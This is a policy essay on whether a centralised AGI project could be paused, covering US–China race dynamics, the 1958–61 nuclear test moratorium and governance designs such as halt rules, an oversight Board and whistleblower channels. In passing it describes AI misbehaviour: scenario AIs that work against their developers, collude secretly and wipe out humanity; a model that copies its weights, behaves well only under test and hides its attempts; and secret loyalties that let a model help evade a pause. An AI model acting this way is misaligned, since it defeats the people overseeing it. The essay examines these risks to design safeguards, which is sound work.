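*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case for building up a lead. He argued that a US government AGI project with a healthy lead could give up some of it to spend extra time on alignment when AI was improving fastest. He expected AI to automate AI research and compress many years of progress into about one. He also thought AI companies were far too careless to keep their secrets from Chinese spies. He predicted that the government would take charge of such a project by about 2027 or 2028, probably by treating the companies much as it treats defence contractors.

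Aschenbrenner didn't think a treaty could provide the same extra time. He expected any agreement to slow down to be unstable, because a country that broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. He wanted the United States and its allies to get clearly ahead first, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

The plan works only if the project's leaders recognise the dangerous period while they are in it and choose to spend the lead.

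*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes such a decision. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. China is about two months behind. It has already gathered its leading developers into one project and stolen the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to restrict the model. Outside researchers help confirm the danger. OpenBrain then shuts down Agent-4 and builds a more transparent successor from an older model.

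A two-month lead is too short for this, so the government extends it by using the Defense Production Act to close the other leading American AGI projects and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, which would equal about eight months of growth at the fourfold rate above. In this story the government merges the projects after deciding to slow down, in order to make the slowdown possible. That avoids much of the problem with a project founded to win a race.

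Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were not recommending the slowdown ending. In the other ending, the same committee sees the same evidence and votes six to four to carry on, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. Even in the slowdown ending, China never pauses. It builds a misaligned superintelligence, which secretly makes a deal with the American one at the Chinese government's expense. The merger gives the US enough time to rebuild its model carefully, but does nothing to make China do the same.

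### Why a rival might not wait

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept the belief of race supporters that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. To give that advantage, the AI would have to be able to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. An American project close to success would then threaten the survival of China and Russia, which would have reason to stop it before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike.

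According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals have not realised how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no need to race them. The second is that the project is secret, but its electricity use, its supply chain and the movements of its researchers would probably reveal it. The third is that the rivals believe they can still win, which requires a close race.

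That last condition is a serious problem for the lead argument, because a lead long enough for a safe pause may also be long enough to convince China that it cannot catch up. In late 2026 China was close enough to believe it could, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If a merger destroyed that belief, China might become more willing to bargain, but also more willing to attack.

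Security good enough to stop China from stealing the project's work would help protect the lead, but Katzke and Futerman think it would also give China more reason to use force. They add that concentrating development in a few heavily guarded places would make it easier to destroy in one attack. They also cite a war game about AI races in which countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

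Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They argued that plans for an AI Manhattan Project wrongly assume rivals will accept permanent domination. They expected rivals to sabotage the project instead, first with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and if necessary by attacking power plants or data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They thought no country could safely bid for sole control of superintelligence, because each could wreck the others' attempts.

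If MAIM works, sabotage could force a country to halt, and the threat of it might persuade the country to agree to a pause beforehand. But MAIM requires each side to see how close the other is, agree roughly on what would justify an attack, and have time to act. If AI research sped up greatly inside a secret project, a rival might notice too late, or attack too early for fear of doing so.

These arguments apply to racing in general, and several American companies close to superintelligence could alarm China as much as one state project would. Chinese satellites can already see their data centres. A merger would make the US government's intentions more obvious, particularly if officials announced that the aim was to beat China. Governments also have to believe in superintelligence before they will risk a war to prevent it, and an American president who publicly dismisses the danger gives rivals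 less reason to expect an all-out attempt to build it.

### Could two state projects agree to stop?

If an arms race left every country worse off, each would prefer to stop when it expected the others to stop, and to race when it expected them to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

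They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each country if both stop and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps these last two numbers, which would make stopping the best choice whatever the other side did.) Let *t* be a country's confidence that its rival will stop and *V* the payoff from racing alone. Stopping is the better choice if

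10*t* ≥ *Vt* + (1 − *t*), or *t* ≥ 1/(11 − *V*).

If *V*, the value of racing alone, is 2, a country should stop if it is at least 11 per cent confident that its rival will. That is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the threshold rises to 50 per cent if *V* is 9, and if *V* is more than 10, no amount of confidence is enough.

Centralising could change *V* for both countries. A merged American project with a long lead might convince its leaders that they could win safely, which would raise *V* and make an agreement less attractive to them. A lead long enough to let a country pause without being overtaken also makes it more tempting to carry on. A government can choose to carry on even if it takes the danger seriously. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence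 it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change its choice only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

The American and Chinese governments would negotiate a pause however many AI companies each country had. Merging each country's companies into a single state project might help its government keep its promise, and would make violations easier to interpret. If a private American company secretly trained a model during a pause, Chinese officials could not be sure whether Washington had approved it, but they would know Washington was responsible if a state project did the same.

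A state project might be harder to inspect, though. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that this problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both the armed forces and the economy depend on it.

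Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes general AI arms control unlikely to work. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet. They suggest keeping the data centres used to train it apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors can visit the training sites without seeing the military systems. By late 2026 this separation looked harder than it had in 2024, since the most capable models were also commercial products. A merger could help if it put the largest training runs at a few sites used only for training. But if the project's data centres were also used for secret military work, both governments would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

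Each country would want to know that the other had no large training runs under way and no hidden data centres, which would mean accounting for chips much as a domestic regulator would. They would also have to agree whether the pause covered reinforcement learning, small experiments and the use of existing models for AI research. Each would also want to know how quickly the other could start again, since both could obey the agreement while one had a new model designed and its data and chips ready.

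### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain once paused nuclear testing for almost three years during a race between their state programmes. Public alarm about testing had grown since 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with the new tests they had planned.

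That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect most explosions above five kilotons. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. American weapons scientists then carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union also resumed testing, and set off its last two explosions in the first days of November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower said these two tests released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it. The moratorium that followed had no treaty, no inspectors and no agreed definition of a test.

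Both American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, obeyed. They depended on the same government for money, bomb material and a place to test. If they had been independent companies, one might have gone on testing. But many of their leading scientists opposed a permanent ban. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle its shock wave by a factor of hundreds, and Edward Teller used this to argue that the Soviet Union could cheat. Supporters of a ban suspected him of looking for excuses, but a small American test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 confirmed that muffling worked, though less well than Latter had calculated.

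The laboratories also did work that came close to breaking the moratorium. From January 1960, Los Alamos secretly carried out 35 experiments to make sure that an accident would not set off a nuclear explosion. Each produced a tiny nuclear reaction that released less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower approved the experiments and did not regard them as weapons tests, but the Soviet Union might have disagreed if it had known about them. A pause on AI training would raise similar disputes, because safety experiments may require developers to train small models or modify large ones.

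Eisenhower let the formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959, but promised not to resume testing without notice. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit meeting collapsed. A crisis over Berlin followed in the summer of 1961. On 10 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told him in a note that this would be a mistake, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others.

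The Soviet government announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but did not start a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In a speech that March, President Kennedy promised never again to accept a moratorium without inspections. He also said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for tests that might never happen.

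The moratorium supports the idea that a government can stop its own programme. Each of the three governments stopped its weapons laboratories for nearly three years without having to persuade a board of directors. But centralisation also helped to end the pause. One man could decide to resume, his scientists could prepare in secret, and Sakharov had no public or rival organisation to appeal to. Kennedy's complaint about scientists suggests that the danger is greatest when only one side can keep its staff ready during a pause.

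The Soviet Union also had more reason to resume, because it had carried out fewer than half as many tests as the United States when the moratorium began. A pause in AI development would similarly preserve the American lead, and China might need something in return.

The 1963 test ban treaty, which replaced the moratorium, was less ambitious. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which countries could detect from outside each other's borders, but left underground testing legal. The two sides had never agreed on how many inspections an underground ban would need. Testing continued underground for decades, so the treaty reduced fallout without stopping the arms race. A ban on only the largest training runs might also be easy to check from abroad, but it would leave developers free to improve their models in other ways.

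AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear testing in one important respect. Instruments around the world detected the Soviet tests within hours, but a training run in an ordinary data centre produces no comparable signal.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

Neither the US nor China had proposed a joint pause by early December 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and China called them the "AI Dialogue". Both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. A further exchange was due in or by November.

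US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel would let each country warn the other promptly if something went seriously wrong. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

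Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A government with a single state project could skip the first step, since its own staff would be reporting to it. But it might be less willing to tell a rival about a failure in a national security programme than about one at a private company.

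Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. This agreement may be the main content of the "joint guardrails" Trump mentioned the next day. No written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. In Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence.

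By early December neither government appeared to have published results from the November exchange. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their armed forces were talking more often but had made slow progress on a separate memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)).

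McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Even so, the incident channel could make a later pause more likely. If one country's AI escaped its developer's control, a prompt and believable warning would give both governments the same evidence at about the same time. Without that warning, each might treat the other's sudden caution as a trick.

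### One project for several countries

An international project would extend centralisation beyond one country. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. If every capable country joined and obeyed, there would be no rival to catch up during a pause, but getting them all to join would be difficult.

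Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a version of such a project meant to be more acceptable to Washington. The project is modelled on Intelsat, which several countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. A monopoly would allow the project to slow down, and according to the note, even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable.

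The voting rules would make some kinds of pause much easier than others. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. It could therefore halt training alone, or block a halt that every other member wanted, unless the treaty treated halting training as a major decision. Major decisions, which include deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Four of the nine founders could therefore block a release, even while the project kept training more capable models.

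The founders would also share control of the hardware. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Forethought proposes these measures mainly to prevent the United States from seizing the project, but governments could also use them to stop a dangerous training run. As with the two supersonic airliners, the chance of a pause would depend heavily on whether one government could act alone. If each of nine governments had an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to stop during a crisis, the chance that at least one would want to stop would be about 61 per cent. If any one of them could stop the whole project, a halt would be far more likely than under a single president, but the risk of an unnecessary halt would also be much higher.

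The note assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but the project would encourage China to join later. Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group is meant to make that easier. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose access to trade in AI. These terms address the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe by giving a rival something to gain from stopping. But China would have to trust a promise from a project that the United States largely controlled, and it would need that promise most once the project was too powerful for China to hold it to its word.

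Until China accepted, the project would still be racing, with more money and chips than the United States has alone. The note proposes training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put the project decisively ahead. According to the note, AGI would arrive sooner, but the project would have more control over when to stop and start. That trade makes sense only if the governments in charge would use the extra control. If they never stopped, the project would have left less time to prepare for the danger.

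## How can an AGI project be set up so that it can still be stopped?

The leaders of a single project might intend to stop it if it became too dangerous. But their staff might not tell them about the danger, or the leaders might have talked themselves out of stopping by then. Rules adopted beforehand could help with both problems. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, then proposed a set of such rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should.

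### What would make the project stop

Technical staff would test their models and report the results to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. In 2025, OpenAI's safety rules used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If computing power grows fourfold each year and better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Reports would then be due a little over three months apart with a factor of two, and about nine months apart with a factor of six.

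The project would have to halt if its AI gained certain abilities, such as guiding an amateur through the whole process of designing and using a biological weapon, and could resume only once it had effective protections against them. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the reporting thresholds well below these limits to give leaders some warning. She thinks a single project has an advantage because it can keep to one set of limits without worrying that a domestic rival has laxer ones. Nobody yet has a complete list of such abilities or reliable tests for them. If good tests can't be developed in time, she thinks that should itself trigger a pause.

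Anyone on the technical staff, however junior, could also tell a designated colleague to halt a training run immediately, even if the model had not crossed a threshold. Senior staff would take turns as the designated colleague and would have no contact with the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota's factories have a similar rule that lets any worker on the production line stop it by pulling a cord.

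A spy or a disgruntled employee could misuse the power to pause the project, so a pause of more than about an hour would need approval from someone more senior. With that limit, false alarms would waste little time. If each of 1,000 staff caused one unnecessary one-hour stop every ten years, the project would lose about 100 hours a year, or roughly 1 per cent of its time.

The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so the order would go through the designated person on site.

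Even if nobody raised an alarm, the project would have to stop at several checkpoints in the development of each model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four: before pre-training, after pre-training, before staff use the model in-house, and before it gets access to more systems, data or computing power. To continue, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe enough. American nuclear regulators expect something similar from reactor designers, who must show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

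Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Under her rules, the project would stop by default, and its leaders would need good evidence to continue.

### Who would decide

A board of civilian technical experts would judge the safety cases and approve each step by a supermajority. Congress would give the board legal power to block training runs and the in-house use of models. The scientists who advised the Manhattan Project had no such power. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. They would rule only on technical safety, not on how the government used its models or negotiated with other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that technical safety can't be fully separated from these political questions,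 because fear of a rival may influence how much risk the members tolerate.

A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Its members would not choose safety methods or decide whether to continue, because people who have already decided to take a risk have more reason to play it down. Internal auditors would check that everyone followed the rules and that the rules worked. The officials who tracked Chinese progress would also work apart from the developers, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

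Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent channel for employees who disagree with a safety decision, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint and has to try to resolve it. Employees could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case, and they could appeal. She also suggests changing whistleblower law, which protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". Such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

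### Following one warning sign

Suppose an engineer finds, after pre-training, that a model has been trying to copy its weights to another computer. The engineer tells the designated colleague, who stops the run.

The warning could also be lost before this. The model might recognise a test and behave well during it. The engineer might also train the model until the attempts stopped, which could only teach it to hide them. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause. That would make sabotage harder, but the run would continue while somebody reviewed the request.

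Within about an hour, the engineer has to justify the pause to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, they pass it to the Board and a senior official within a few more hours. Each extension needs approval from more senior people, so the engineer has to keep persuading them until the case reaches the Board. The burden of proof then shifts to the technical teams, who must present a safety case, and the Board can let training resume only by a supermajority. The pause is therefore most vulnerable in its first few hours, when less senior staff can decide that the alarm was false.

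Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending emergency messages to the president and the relevant teams simultaneously, so that an alarm is harder to suppress. She models this on CRITIC, a system the US government introduced in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a president who receives a message quickly may still not find it persuasive, and one who disagreed with the Board could try to replace its members.

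As a rough illustration, suppose a justified warning has a 90 per cent chance of getting past each of five stages: the engineer, the designated colleague, the compliance and risk teams, the Board and the president. Its chance of getting past all five is then 59 per cent. A dissent channel that gave it a second, independent route to the Board, as likely to succeed as the first, would raise this to 75 per cent. More routes could not raise it above 81 per cent, because the warning would still have to get past the Board and the president.

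### Turning away from a national project

A project may also need to recognise that its whole strategy is too dangerous, even if no single model has crossed a threshold. Barnett and Scher ask how a national project would discover this, who would have the authority to change course, and why leaders would agree to if it meant giving up power.

They suggest using easier problems to judge whether developers can solve harder ones. If developers can't stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules, they will probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties. By that standard there was already cause for concern in June 2026, when officials learned of a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. But a project needs to decide beforehand how many such failures would be enough to abandon its strategy. Otherwise it can explain each one away as a flaw that the next model will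 fix. Barnett and Scher argue that a racing project would also solve only its easiest problems, because noticing and solving problems both take time.

They don't say what would make leaders give up power, but they suggest that the project could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt, perhaps as a "verification megaproject" that helped ensure other countries complied. Its leaders would keep a large staff and an important mission, which might make the change easier to accept. Scientists could likewise move to other work during the 2014 pause on some virus research. Hastings-Woodhouse would start work on the enforcement technology early, in a separate programme at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

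The government could also make more use of the models it already had. Barnett and Scher point out that AI systems able to replace human workers might give a country a large economic advantage without becoming any more capable. The country would then give up less by stopping development than officials feared.

### A project that does only pre-training

Davidson's narrower single project would do pre-training, safety testing, and the later training needed for those tests and for making AI research agents. The law would ban it from everything else, including political lobbying and selling AI services, and the government would monitor it closely. Private companies would handle products, and Davidson wanted more than five of them. He thought more work was needed to establish whether such limits on the project would hold.

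This would make some pauses easier. The project would have no customers of its own to lose, and the companies could keep improving their products with existing models. They would also have the expertise to question the project's safety claims about its models. But a long pause would leave them without new models to sell, so they might lobby to end it.

Under this design, some AI development could also continue during a pause. The companies could keep making their copies more capable through reinforcement learning, so stopping all progress would again mean stopping several developers. The project would still have its AI research agents and could use them to prepare the next model.

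### A body that approves larger training runs

If several projects remained, Forethought suggests that they could need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. The body would have some of the Board's power to refuse. Unlike a board that oversees a single project, it could compare rival companies' safety cases. If four companies reported a problem and the fifth said its model didn't have it, the body would know to ask about the difference.

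Approval might become routine, as critics of Amodei's proposals feared. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints could help prevent this, because companies would have to produce a new safety case at each stage and the body would need a supermajority to approve it. The body could also refuse every company at once if none had a convincing case.

### Could a powerful project ignore its own rules?

Forethought asks what would keep a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful. A state project that shares its models only because of a rule can stop sharing them as soon as somebody changes the rule, whereas a company that sells its best models because its rivals do can't easily stop selling them, since it would lose its customers. Forethought had seen no plan robust enough to solve this problem.

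The government could weaken Hastings-Woodhouse's Board long before the project became powerful. She models the Board's appointment process on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) lost its quorum of three in January 2025 when its chair retired, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Another member left in October, and President Trump had still not nominated anyone since returning to office, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). A recent law stops most members from staying on after their terms end, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The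 Spokesman-Review reported GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum the board could offer only non-binding advice. An April 2026 letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) still listed only one member.

The president may also be able to dismiss members of the AGI Board. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission without the reasons Congress had required, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains. The Court left open a possible exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A Board that could forbid a training run would almost certainly exercise executive power. A purely advisory Board might qualify for the exception, but the project could ignore its advice.

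A supermajority rule gives limited protection against this. Suppose a five-member Board needs four votes to approve a step, and each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a doubtful safety case. The Board would approve it 34 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent under a simple majority. If the president replaced two members with people who always voted yes, the chance of approval would rise to 65 per cent, removing most of the benefit. The rule would rarely block a good safety case. If each of the original members had a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, the Board would approve it 92 per cent of the time.

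Empty seats on the Board would matter less if the law made the project stop by default. Nuclear weapons sites can keep operating when the DNFSB has no quorum, because they don't need its approval. An AGI project that needed the Board's approval could not lawfully pass a checkpoint while the Board had too few members to vote. A president who fired members would have to persuade the Senate to confirm replacements before the project could continue. Congress would have to write this default into the law explicitly, and could also ban spending on unapproved training runs.

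A president might still break the law, and the people who operate the chips would work for him. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that run only with a valid licence, as a way to enforce international agreements. A government could use them at home too. If the Board issued licences that lasted a month, an unapproved run would stop when its licences expired. She cites a RAND report's forecast that such technology will take several years to develop and deploy. A government that owned the chips might also find a way around the licences, or force the Board to hand over the keys.

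The pre-training-only project would also be vulnerable. It would have the country's best models and could stop sharing them. The companies would notice immediately and probably object, but they might not be able to train replacements.

The objection applies least to the approval body, because it has no models of its own to gain power from. But a company could still become powerful enough to defy it. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, those models would be about 11 months behind. This would limit the leading company's power, but it would also put dangerous models in more hands, which could make a later pause harder to enforce.

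### Who could restart it, or keep it running in secret?

Whoever can stop the only project can usually restart it, as Khrushchev did with Soviet nuclear tests in 1961. A leader could also announce a pause while a small group secretly continued training or kept using the best model. Outsiders might not be able to tell a false pause from a real one, because neither would produce new releases. If the government had also closed every other project, a false pause would leave that group with the only frontier model in the country.

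Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make an AI serve its developers or a small group. A single project could probably install them more easily, because fewer independent experts would be able to find them. A model with a secret loyalty to a president could help him evade his own pause.

Automation would make secret training easier to conceal because fewer people would need to know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it within a year. If 100 people know, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 13 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is 82 per cent. Whistleblower protections would therefore help less as the project needed fewer people. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the Board limit how much authority the AI systems have and how far they speed up research,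 which would keep more people involved.

She largely leaves the concentration of power out of scope, but she does want a plan for what to do if a group inside the project tries to seize power. The plan might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The president would have a large part in either, so the plan would be much less useful if he belonged to the group.

Barnett and Scher see a similar danger in the long moratorium they favour, because central control of computing power could support an authoritarian government. They suggest studying arrangements that require several parties to act together, and ask when a moratorium could safely allow an exception for one secure, closely monitored project. Such an exception would give whoever controlled the project an advantage over everyone who had stopped.

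The table compares how the designs divide these powers, assuming that everyone follows the rules.

| Design | Who can stop training? | Who must agree to restart it? | Who might expose secret training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State project with no special rules | The president | The president | Its own staff |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Any technical employee for a short time, the Board or the president for longer | A supermajority of the Board | Staff, auditors and risk monitors |
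| Pre-training-only project | The government | The government | Staff, government monitors and the companies that use its models |
| Several companies with an approval body | The body for all of them, or each company for itself | The body and at least one company | Staff, rival companies and the body's inspectors |

Davidson's design spreads the power to profit from AI much more than the power to stop or restart it. A government that adopted it could add Hastings-Woodhouse's Board and checkpoints, since the two designs don't conflict. The approval body most clearly divides the power to restart, though after a long pause, officials who wanted training to resume would probably find a willing company.
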